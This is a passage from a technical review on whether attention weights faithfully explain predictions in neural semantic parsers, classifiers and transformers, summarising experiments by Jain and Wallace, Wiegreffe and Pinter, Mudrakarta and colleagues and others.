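Tutek and Šnajder measured how evenly real BiLSTMs spread evidence across their hidden states. In two-label classifiers, they computed the probability that each hidden state, on its own, would give to the predicted label. A state with no evidence either way would give 0.5. The average was 0.89 for short news articles, 0.71 for single sentences from film reviews, 0.63 for whole film reviews and 0.57 for hospital records of nearly 2,000 words. In the news classifier, almost any word's hidden state could have produced the answer.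 Nobody has published this figure for the robot parser, but the mixing is probably strong there too, because its commands are only a few words long and no word is far from the verb.

### The case against attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both properties on BiLSTMs with the kind of attention the robot parser uses, across text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

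For the correlations, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with one from gradients and one from leave-one-out. They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They also ran the comparison on an averaging encoder, a simpler network that processes each word separately, so no hidden state contains information about the other words. These are the average values for three of the datasets.

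| Texts and label | BiLSTM, attention and gradients | BiLSTM, attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences), negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| SST, positive | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| IMDb, positive | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
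| 20 Newsgroups, hockey | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.40 means that attention and gradients rank 70% of word pairs in the same order. At 0.08 they agree on 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With the averaging encoder, they agree on about 83% to 85%, which suggests that the mixing of hidden states is the main cause of the disagreement, as Jain and Wallace suspected.

One objection is that τ counts every pair of words, although most words in a film review are irrelevant and their ranking is noise. Jain and Wallace concede this but reply that such noise should also have lowered the averaging encoder's figures and the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures correlated with each other considerably better than attention did with either, except on the inference dataset SNLI. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might still agree with the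 other measures about the few most important words. This is a sizeable concession for someone looking for shortcuts, because those are the words that matter.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states fixed and shuffled its attention weights among the words 100 times. Often the prediction hardly moved, even when a single word had held most of the weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

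$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac12\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i \beta_i \ln\frac{\beta_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i+\beta_i}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention maps is 0 if the maps are identical. If one map puts all its weight on "take" and the other puts all its weight on "the", each half of the formula gives ½ ln 2, and the total of about 0.69 is the maximum. For many texts, the divergence between the original and adversarial weights was close to that maximum.

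In one scathing film review, for instance, the original map highlighted "waste", and the classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. An adversarial map highlighted "was" instead, but the probability stayed at 0.01. A reader who saw only the second map would explain the same prediction quite differently.

The one clear exception was a set of hospital records, in which a few words are nearly conclusive evidence that a patient has diabetes. For patients whom the classifier labelled diabetic, changing the attention weights changed the output. This suggests attention might help detect shortcuts, since a shortcut word is also a single strong cue, but the result may not extend to short commands. The records are about 1,900 words long, so most hidden states are far from the word that indicates diabetes and may no longer carry information about it. In a command like "take the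 red shoes", every hidden state is within three words of the verb.

### Removing the most-attended parts

Serrano and Smith used a test that is easier for attention to pass. They checked only whether the hidden states with the highest weights mattered most to the final layer, not which words those states represent. Their classifiers sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, with five or ten possible labels. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so that the total was again 1.

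In their main model, which attends to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences usually had similar weights. So the weights contain some information about which sentences affect the output. Yet for 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, removing either sentence left the predicted label unchanged. This is partly because a long review may say the same thing in several sentences, which can also hide a sentence's importance in leave-one-out tests.

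They then removed hidden states one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the label changed. A good ranking should change the label after few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order but more than ranking by gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each attention weight changes. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the label first on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

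The type of encoder made a large difference. With recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large part of the text before the label changed. Labels changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, in which each hidden state covers only a word and two neighbours on either side. They changed sooner still with no encoder, and attention was then about as good a ranking as the gradient, or better. In the networks that attend directly to words, leaving out the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by three to six points. Someone who needs readable maps might accept that loss. A parser for short commands might lose less accuracy, because a verb and a "to" are enough to identify many of the frames.

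### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace with experiments on the same classification datasets. They found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that training adjusts the attention weights together with the hidden states and the final layer, so how each part works depends on the others. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the network that computes them and picked new ones separately for every text, without producing a model that would compute the new weights itself. They acknowledge that the network might be unlikely to produce these adversarial weights.

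Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation need not be the only one, since "existence does not entail exclusivity". A classifier that reduces 179 hidden states to a single yes-or-no score can reach that score in many ways, and the weights it used might still be informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this depends on what one wants from a map. If a plausible account is enough, the existence of other accounts is not a problem. If someone wants to know which words were responsible for the output, they agree that it is a problem when very different weights give the same prediction.

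Their four tests are meant to show when the objection holds. One replaces learned attention with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight, and retrains the network from scratch. The scores below are F1 (the F-measure), from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (acute or chronic, hospital records) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
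| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three datasets, attention adds less than one point. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that the two news datasets are useless for settling the dispute. Excluding those datasets removes Jain and Wallace's most striking correlations, the 0.08 and 0.13 on 20 Newsgroups. But the correlations were also below 0.5 on IMDb and both hospital datasets, where attention does help, so the exclusion doesn't establish attention as a reliable explanation.

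Another test measures how much attention maps vary without an adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, or seeds. The maps were surprisingly stable on SST. For patients without diabetes, they varied almost arbitrarily, so we would expect an adversary to be able to find different weights for those patients.

The experimenters also used a BiLSTM's attention weights to fix how much each word counts in a simpler model, which processes each word without its context. If those weights fall on informative words, they should help the simpler model.

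| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Learned by the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-level model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. It usually performed much worse with the adversarial weights, and on two datasets they gave results well below those from uniform weights. The Anemia dataset is an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to its uneven labels and to adversarial maps that stayed closer to the original.

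These adversarial weights came from the remaining test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions with different attention. On IMDb, the second model kept an F1 of 0.906 while its maps diverged from the originals by 0.41 on average, and its predicted probabilities differed from the first model's by only 0.014 on average. Pushing the maps further apart reduced accuracy more than one would expect from Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirm that alternative maps exist and say that this should make anyone looking for one true explanation hesitate.

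The guided model is their best evidence that ordinary training puts attention weight on informative words. Its score doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because the guided model is a different model. The score also doesn't distinguish good cues from shortcuts, since a model guided by a map full of shortcuts would score very well on test data collected the same way as the training data.

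The robot parser's weights would probably fail this test. In "get the dishes from the dining room", over 90% of the weight is on "the", so a word-level model would have to choose among 16 frames based mostly on that word. If the model did worse with the parser's weights than with uniform ones, that would be good evidence that the parser attends to positions for the information they hold from other words in the sentence.

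### Does the robot parser need its attention?

The rule about unneeded attention applies to the robot parser, because Mensio and colleagues trained their 2018 networks both with and without attention. One network had three layers, like the later parser whose maps they studied. The other had two layers and combined the steps of finding and naming roles.

| Network | Frames, with attention | Frames, without | Naming roles, with attention | Naming roles, without |
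|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 94.44% | 95.37% | 94.69% | 91.90% |
| Two layers | 96.29% | 94.44% | 92.30% | 92.45% |

The three-layer network chose frames slightly better without attention, and the two-layer network chose them slightly worse. Both choose the frame in the same kind of bidirectional first layer, so it would be odd if attention really helped one and hurt the other. The differences are also tiny, about five and ten commands if the scores cover the whole corpus of 527. But 94.44%, 95.37% and 96.29% match 102, 103 and 104 correct answers out of 108, about a fifth of the corpus, so the scores may come from a single fold. In that case, the networks differ by only one or two commands.

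By Wiegreffe and Pinter's rule, then, the frame maps of the three-layer parser explain nothing. That would weaken the low LU-alignment as evidence of bias, because a parser that can choose frames just as well without attention can put the weight almost anywhere without choosing worse.

The rule is too strict, though. It concerns whether a network could do without attention if it had been trained without it, but a network trained with attention may have come to depend on it. Tutek and Šnajder made the weights uniform in classifiers already trained with attention, without retraining them. On 20 Newsgroups, F1 fell by 9.8 points, compared with 0.8 for Wiegreffe and Pinter's retrained network. On the diabetes records, any change to the weights reduced F1 to zero, although a network trained with uniform weights reached 0.706.

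The 2018 comparison shows that the parser didn't need attention to choose frames. Shuffling the learned attention weights in the trained parser would test whether its answers still depended on them. If the frames stayed the same, the maps would be irrelevant to the choice of frame. If the frames changed, the hidden state at "the" would matter, but it would still be unclear which words that state represents.

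Attention seems to have helped more with naming roles. The three-layer network lost 2.8 points on that task without it, and Mensio and colleagues called attention crucial because it lets the top layer focus on all the words that fill a role. The two-layer network showed no such loss. Unfortunately, their later study looked only at the frame maps, even though the case for reading the role maps is a little better.

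Attention alignment was also worse than chance in another small corpus, as it was for the parser. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM with attention to recognise whether one thing is good or bad for another, using about 700 examples of such relations and 2,300 pairs with none. They found the most influential word in each sentence by masking words one at a time, then counted how many words a person would have to check, in order of attention weight, before reaching it. The average was more than eight. Over 70% of the attention weight lay on words ranked above the influential one, compared with 50% for random attention.

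Zhong and colleagues conclude that attention trained on small datasets can be systematically wrong, not just noisy. In one typical sentence, "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the model put the weight on "Medicare" instead of "hurt", again one word to the right. They compared attention with what influenced the model, not with a linguistic theory, so the error they found is in the attention map. A low LU-alignment on 526 commands could have the same cause.

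Training the attention on words that people had marked as relevant reduced the number of words to check to between two and three. On a second corpus with longer marked passages, the same training made the maps more plausible to human judges, but the maps were not faithful, since a reader would still have had to check 17 words.

### Keeping hidden states close to their words

If mixing is the trouble, one remedy is to make each hidden state keep more of its own word. Tutek and Šnajder point out that a classifier has no reason to do this by default, because training rewards only the correct label. They added a penalty on the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and the vector $e_t$ that represents the word at that position, averaged over the $T$ words of the text:

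$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

The number δ sets the strength of the penalty. As an alternative, they trained the network to predict hidden words from their context in addition to predicting the label, which also forces it to retain information about individual words. They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained networks to see how much the answers depended on those weights. The table gives F1 in per cent for ordinary networks and for networks with the distance penalty.

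| Dataset | Ordinary network | Loss after shuffling | With penalty | Loss after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by at most about a point and made the answers depend far more on where the attention weight falls. It also reduced how much the evidence spread across hidden states. In the news classifier, the average probability that a single hidden state gave to the predicted label fell from 0.89 to 0.62.

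Tutek and Šnajder describe the method as "by no means foolproof", and their preliminary runs with deeper networks support that caution. In an ordinary three-layer LSTM, shuffling the attention weights on 20 Newsgroups made no difference. The remedies also tended to have less effect as the networks got deeper, though not on every dataset.

Their definition of faithfulness also creates a problem for detecting bias. They call an attention map faithful if it puts most of its weight on words that a human reader would judge relevant to the task. Under the definition Jacovi and Goldberg defend, that is plausibility. If a parser relied on "the" and its map correctly showed this, the map would count as unfaithful. The penalty doesn't depend on this definition, though, and would be worth trying on the robot parser. If the weight stayed on "the" even when its hidden state had to resemble the word "the",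 it would be much harder to argue that the weight was passing on information about the verb.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) addresses the same problem by making the hidden states within a text less alike. When the experimenters removed hidden states in order of attention weight, the modified model's label changed after far fewer removals than an ordinary LSTM's. In question answering, the ordinary LSTM's answer also changed after few removals, because removing the states at the answer words removes the information it needs to answer.

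Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, took a third approach and multiplied each word's contribution by a learned score that ignores context. The benefit for a person reading raw attention weights was mixed. In LSTMs, deleting the word with the highest weight changed 6.2% of decisions before the modification and about 5% after it, although on average they had to delete somewhat fewer words to change a decision. Most of the improvement appeared only when they ranked words by the attention weight times its gradient, which an ordinary attention map doesn't show. By that ranking, deleting the top word changed 8.3% of decisions before the modification and around 13% after it.

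None of these remedies account for deliberate deception. Developers can train a model so that its attention weights don't show its reliance on a word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, even though they use attention scores to look for shortcuts themselves.

### Later assessments

Most of these experiments tested small recurrent classifiers of English text with a single layer of attention. Their results apply well to the robot parser but poorly to current language models.

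Even among the older models, the answer depends on the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, reports a finding that attention agrees with other importance measures when the input has two parts, such as a question and a passage, but is not faithful when it has only one. Jain and Wallace's figures support this only partly. Attention and leave-one-out correlated somewhat better on SNLI's sentence pairs (0.43 to 0.44) than on SST's single sentences, but the correlation was just 0.16 on questions about CNN articles. The robot parser chooses a frame for a single command, so it belongs to the group of tasks for which attention was reported to be unfaithful.

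Theoretical work hasn't settled the question either. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) mathematically analyses a network with one attention layer and concludes that gradients and perturbations of the input give more insight than attention weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends a modified form of attention in transformers, for which replacing the weights does change the predictions. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the question as contested and noted that the earlier studies had mostly tested classifiers rather than models that generate text.

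Researchers agree more on what to do in practice. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that nobody can establish a cause from attention weights without intervening in the model. People who still use attention as an explanation increasingly accept this. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and treats its attention over the sentences as a partial explanation. To check that explanation, the researchers removed the sentences with the highest weights and recorded how the predictions changed.

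## What has been found in other semantic parsers?

Other semantic parsers have similar faults, but researchers found most of them without looking at attention weights. The most detailed diagnosis, of a parser that answers questions about tables, used integrated gradients. Other studies altered the input, compared scores on different kinds of sentences, or retrained a parser on different data. The only evidence from attention weights comes from a 2014 grammar parser and a 2026 database tool.

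### Right answers from the wrong program

*Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that turns a question about a table into a short program. In each of four steps, Neural Programmer picks one of 15 operations, such as counting rows or finding the largest value, and a column to apply it to. After training on about 10,000 questions, it answered 34.2% of new ones correctly, not far below the best parser at the time, which got 37.1%.

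The parser's training data contain only questions and answers, not the programs that produce the answers. In a medal table sorted by gold medals, "take the first row" gives the same answer as "find the row with the most golds", so training does not favor the second program.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) found that a semantic parser could answer correctly by relying on the order of a table's rows. They applied integrated gradients to each operation the parser chose, using an empty question with the same table as the baseline. For "which nation earned the most gold medals", the parser chose "prev", which in effect drops the last row, then "first", which takes the first row, and printed the nation. The answer was right because the table happened to list the nation with the most gold medals first.

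Given an empty question, the parser would have chosen "max", the operation this question needs, instead of "first". These are the scores for the switch to "first".

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| "gold" | 0.98 |
| "most" | −0.62 |
| "nation" | −0.42 |
| Remaining words and a marker for column matches | −0.91 |
| Separate signal for matches with column names | 1.96 |
| Total | 0.99 |

The total is close to 1 because the probability of "first" rose from almost 0 to almost 1. "Gold" pushed the parser towards the wrong operation, and "most" pushed it away from that operation. The largest score belongs to a signal the parser computes by matching the question against the column names.

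Neural Programmer uses attention over the question, but an attention map would have missed much of this. Attention weights can't be negative, and they don't cover the column signal. The part of the network that picks operations also receives the question's final hidden state directly, so information about the words can bypass the attention weights.

Across many questions, Mudrakarta and colleagues found that words such as "in", "at" and "the" influenced the choice of operation more than nouns and adjectives did. In their list of trigger words, however, "most" and "largest" correctly triggered "max", while "the" and "not" triggered "min", and "many" triggered "prev".

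They then tested the diagnosis by changing the questions. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and the parser gave a wrong answer when "at" was removed. Deleting such content-free words from the questions the parser had answered correctly reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. Accuracy could only fall in this test, because it left out the questions the parser had got wrong. The shortened questions are still realistic, since people type phrases like "top ethnicity" into search boxes.

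Adding words reduced accuracy far more. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote four phrases that contain irrelevant triggers but leave the meaning of the question unchanged, and two control phrases from words with low scores. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Phrase | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| if its all the same | 21.8 | 18.7 |
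| in not many words | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| one way or another | 23.5 | 20.0 |
| please answer (control) | 32.3 | 30.7 |
| do you know (control) | 31.2 | 29.5 |

The four trigger phrases together reduced accuracy to 3.3%. This measure counts a question as correct only if the answer stays correct with every phrase in both positions, so it overstates the effect of any one phrase. With the two controls together, accuracy was 27.1%. The fairest comparison is with the first two trigger phrases, which also give four versions of each question and reduced accuracy to 5.6%.

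The controls make this good evidence that the word scores are meaningful, as well as good evidence against the parser. If the scores were meaningless, phrases built from high-scoring words should do no more harm than "please answer". The same test would work for words that an attention map highlights.

Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the parser on altered tables to measure how often it relied on table layout. Accuracy fell by almost a third, from 33.5% to 23%. The questions stayed the same, so the drop was due to the changes to the tables, not the wording.

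The tables also biased the parser before it read any question. About 37% of the operations it chose were the same as with an empty question. On medal tables, it tended to drop the last row, perhaps because some medal tables in the training data end with a row of totals. It recognised such tables by column names like "rank" and "bronze", so it could also drop a real competitor from a table without a totals row.

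### Does attention help parsers trained on little data?

The robot-command parser chose frames about as well without attention, which makes its attention maps harder to interpret. Other parsers trained on small datasets have given conflicting results.

In *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014) trained a network to write out the grammatical structure of a sentence, which is syntactic rather than semantic parsing. Attention made up for much of the shortage of training data. With 40,000 training sentences, the network's F1 was below 70 without attention and 88.3 with it. A network without attention reached 90.5 only after training on about seven million sentences that an existing parser had labelled.

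The attention map from Vinyals and colleagues also looks sensible. The weight is concentrated on one word at a time and moves from left to right as the network writes the tree. But they point out that the network reads the sentence backwards, so the hidden state at each word also contains information about every word after it.

Forty thousand sentences is still about 76 times the size of the robot corpus. *Practical Semantic Parsing for Spoken Language Understanding* (Damonte, Chung and Goel, 2019) tested a parser on smaller datasets, including the eight domains of Overnight, a collection of questions paired with database queries. Removing attention raised the share of exactly correct parses in all eight domains, by 2.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The table shows three of those domains, along with a set of geography questions called NLmaps and four domains from a commercial voice assistant.

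| Dataset | Training sentences | With attention | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight, calendar | 535 | 38.1% | 43.5% |
| Overnight, housing | 601 | 19.0% | 29.6% |
| Overnight, social network | 2,828 | 44.9% | 51.2% |
| NLmaps | 1,200 | 44.9% | 43.5% |
| Assistant, closet | 943 | 17.6% | 35.9% |
| Assistant, cinema | 13,180 | 31.5% | 35.5% |
| Assistant, recipes | 18,721 | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| Assistant, search | 23,706 | 35.6% | 34.9% |

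Damonte and colleagues conclude that attention tends to help with large datasets and hurt with small ones, but they note two exceptions. Attention helped slightly on NLmaps, even though it is a small dataset. They suggest this is because its queries draw on 160 different end symbols, such as names and values, whereas no Overnight domain has more than 56. The number of symbols can't explain the other exception, cinema, a large dataset with 806 symbols where attention hurt.

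How the parser uses attention also seems to matter. When Damonte and colleagues let the parser use attention scores to copy words from the request into the query, accuracy rose to 56.9% on cinema and 60.7% on NLmaps. Choosing one of 16 frames for a robot command involves no copying, so the robot parser could not have gained this way.

Dataset size can't be the whole explanation. *Measuring Alignment Bias in Neural Seq2Seq Semantic Parsers* (Locatelli and Quattoni, 2022) used a dataset of only 880 questions about US geography, and attention still raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points in English, German and Italian. The parser produces its output one symbol at a time, like the translation networks that attention first helped, so the parser's design may matter more than the amount of data.

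### A preference for the same word order

Locatelli and Quattoni mainly wanted to know whether these parsers handle all word orders equally well. They marked which words in each question correspond to which symbols in the query. For "What is the largest state?", the query is answer(largest(state(all))), and "largest" comes before "state" in both. Italian usually puts the adjective after the noun, so the parser has to reverse the order. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

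| Language | Questions in the same order as the query | Same order, with attention | Reordered, with attention | Same order, without | Reordered, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 87 | 74 | 80 | 61 |
| German | 65 | 73 | 54 | 69 | 46 |
| Italian | 52 | 84 | 71 | 80 | 63 |

Attention narrowed the gap by 4 to 6 points in each language, but a large gap remained. BART, which was pretrained on English text, still scored 87% on same-order questions and 80% on reordered ones.

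The accuracy gap between questions that keep the order of the query and those that don't is as large in Italian as in English, even though most English questions keep that order and only about half of the Italian ones do. The gap is therefore more likely to come from the network's design, or from reordered questions being harder in other ways, than from dataset bias. Locatelli and Quattoni compared accuracy, not attention weights, but their annotations could be used to check whether the weights fall on the right words.

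### How more data can weaken a cue

Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues (2022) found in *When More Data Hurts* that enlarging a dataset can make a rare category harder to learn, so collecting more data may not be a good remedy if small datasets encourage shortcuts. They imitated a company adding a feature to a voice assistant, keeping the number of training examples for the new feature fixed while the rest of the dataset grew.

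In one experiment on intent recognition, the task of sorting requests into types such as "play the radio", each new intent had 30 examples while the full training set grew from 750 to 18,000. Another experiment used a semantic parser for calendar requests, with 100 examples of each new function while the training set grew from 5,000 to almost 120,000. Overall accuracy rose in both experiments, but accuracy on the new intent or function often fell.

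They call the main cause source signal dilution. A new function such as FindManager has a few trigger words, in this case "manager", "boss" and "supervisor". The strength of the signal is the share of training examples containing a trigger word that really belong to the function:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{examples with a trigger word and the function}}{\text{all examples with a trigger word}}$$

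In a small dataset, all 100 sentences with these words might be requests to find a manager, which gives a strength of 1. A larger dataset also includes sentences like "Add my manager's wife", which need a different function. With 67 of these, the strength falls to 100/167, or about 0.6. This would not affect a parser that interpreted the whole sentence, but one that relies on the word "manager" would lose its best cue.

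Most of the decline in accuracy disappeared when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced the conflicting sentences with others that contained no trigger words, keeping the new function's share of the data the same. This happened in both an LSTM parser and models built on BERT. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the function makes up an ever smaller share of the data as the dataset grows, by duplicating its examples and by using a training method that concentrates on whichever group does worst. Both helped in some cases, but accuracy often still fell as the dataset grew.

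This intervention shows that the conflicting sentences are harmful, but the strength formula may not capture how. One of their tests used 32 copies of each FindManager example, which would make the strength in the example above 3,200/3,267, or 0.98. If only strength mattered, copying should have worked nearly as well as removal. Perhaps the variety of conflicting sentences matters more than their share.

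Removing them does little to fix the problem either. The intent classifier became less accurate on requests that contain a trigger word but belong to another intent, so it had come to rely more on the word. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose the trigger words by hand rather than through attention. A similar conflict may help explain why the robot-command parser chose frames less accurately after FrameNet was added to its training data.

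### Text-to-SQL with language models

The modern equivalent of Neural Programmer is a text-to-SQL model, which turns a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model receives the database's schema (its tables and columns) and has to work out which ones the question needs. This step is called schema linking, and an obvious shortcut is to look for columns whose names appear in the question.

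Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, found that a small transformer took such a shortcut. Requests in its training data always used the exact names in the schema, as in "Show me the salary from employees". By swapping names in either the request or the schema, the researchers found that the model took table names from the schema but copied column names from the request. This would fail if someone asked for "earnings" and the column was called "salary", so they built a version of the dataset with synonyms to force models to learn how words in the request relate to names in the schema.

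Large models' answers also depend on how a database is laid out. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, stored the same social-media data in ten equivalent layouts and asked four leading models the same 15 questions. Across pairs of layouts, Gemini's queries returned the same answer 82% of the time on average, Claude's 68%, ChatGPT's 44% and DeepSeek's 34%. Agreement was higher on a second dataset, ranging from 47% to 89%, probably because the questions were clearer and some of the models were newer.

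One question was how many clips came from each live stream. In one layout, live streams shared a table with other live content, with the type in a separate column. Claude's query did not filter by type, so it returned about 2,000 extra rows. This mistake fits Kanchinadam and colleagues' view that models often rely on surface matches between the question and the schema. But their experiment measures inconsistency, not its cause, and some of the disagreements came from ambiguous questions or invalid SQL.

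*SynSQL* (2026) reports a result closer to the one from the altered tables. When the experimenters varied the contents of the database, every model they tested scored lower than on a single database, and the models' ranking sometimes changed. A wrong query can return the right answer by luck, as "take the first row" did in the medal table.

Attention weights contain information about schema links. In *AttnLink*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to copy the name of one relevant column. Before the model wrote anything, they measured how much attention the last position of the prompt gave to each column name, and ranked the columns by that weight. They scored rankings by mean average precision, which is 100% when every needed column comes before every unneeded one. On BIRD, a benchmark of realistic databases, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 79.8% without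 extra training, compared with 71.8% for a dedicated ranking model. Training the attention directly on the correct columns raised the score to 96.0%.

These results are less useful for diagnosing bias than they appear. Only a few of the model's many sets of attention weights ranked columns well. Song and colleagues chose the best one by how well it agreed with the right columns on 400 questions with known answers, which is a test of plausibility. The same set was the best on two other benchmarks, so its success wasn't limited to one dataset. But a column could get a high weight because it fits the question or merely because its name appears in it. Song and colleagues call the attention an "operational rather than causal signal".

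### Intent detection

Choosing an intent is very similar to choosing a frame for a robot command, and accurate intent classifiers also often rely on words that linguists would not expect. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) used integrated gradients to find the important words in a request and compared them with its main verb and that verb's arguments. BERT classified 97.2% of requests correctly on ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, and 98.3% on SNIPS, a set of voice commands. But the F-measure for agreement between the two sets of words was only 0.32 on ATIS and 0.41 on SNIPS.

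This resembles the robot parser's low alignment scores, but mixed hidden states can't explain the disagreement here because integrated gradients assign importance to the input words themselves. The linguistic standard might still be the wrong one for the task. In "show me flights to Boston", the verb "show" does little to identify the intent, so a good classifier could ignore it.

ATIS requires little understanding of sentences. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) found that a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs scored 95.2%, almost the same as RoBERTa's 95.9%. About 71% of the test requests have the same intent, asking about flights. Claude Haiku, which received a list of the intents but no training examples, scored 84.1%, partly because it had not been shown how the dataset labels requests that combine two intents.

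The order changed on requests that fit none of the available intents. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents, the word-counting classifier recognised 36.4% of these out-of-scope requests, RoBERTa 58.1% and Claude Haiku 85.6%. A classifier that relies on single words will go wrong when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar request. RoBERTa may have made its mistakes for the same reason, but Rodrigues and Vas measured only accuracy. One could test this by replacing the familiar words in the requests RoBERTa got wrong and checking whether it still assigned them to the same intent.

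## How can attention be read in transformers and large language models?

A transformer produces many attention maps for a single sentence, and none of them shows the whole path from the words to the output. Researchers can pick one map or combine several, but every way of doing so makes assumptions that often fail. They get better evidence by changing what one part of the network does and recording whether the output changes, though people can misread that evidence too.

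### From four weights to five thousand

The robot parser computes one attention weight per word. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a weight for every pair of tokens. It multiplies each token's hidden state $x_i$ by three matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$, and the output is a weighted sum of the values:

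$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key.

One such calculation is called an attention head. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. BERT adds a classification token at the start of a sentence and a separator token at the end, so "take the red shoes" becomes six tokens. For this sentence, the model produces 144 attention maps of 36 weights each, or 5,184 weights in total, compared with four in the robot parser.

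An attention weight does not necessarily show how important a word is. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes the weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is", but even if that were true of a single layer, a feature vector can contain information from more than one word. After the first layer, the hidden state at "shoes" already contains something of every token that "shoes" attended to. By the fifth layer, a weight on "shoes" applies to a blend of the whole sentence.

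Information can also bypass attention. A transformer uses a residual connection to add the output of its heads to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it. Information in a token's hidden state at layer three is therefore still there at layer four, even if no head attended to that token.

### Averaging the heads at the classification token

BERT-style classifiers predict a label from the classification token's last hidden state. The simplest way to get a single attention map is therefore to average the attention weights across the last layer's heads and show only the weights from that token. This method treats every head as equally important and assumes that each hidden state in the last layer still represents its own word.

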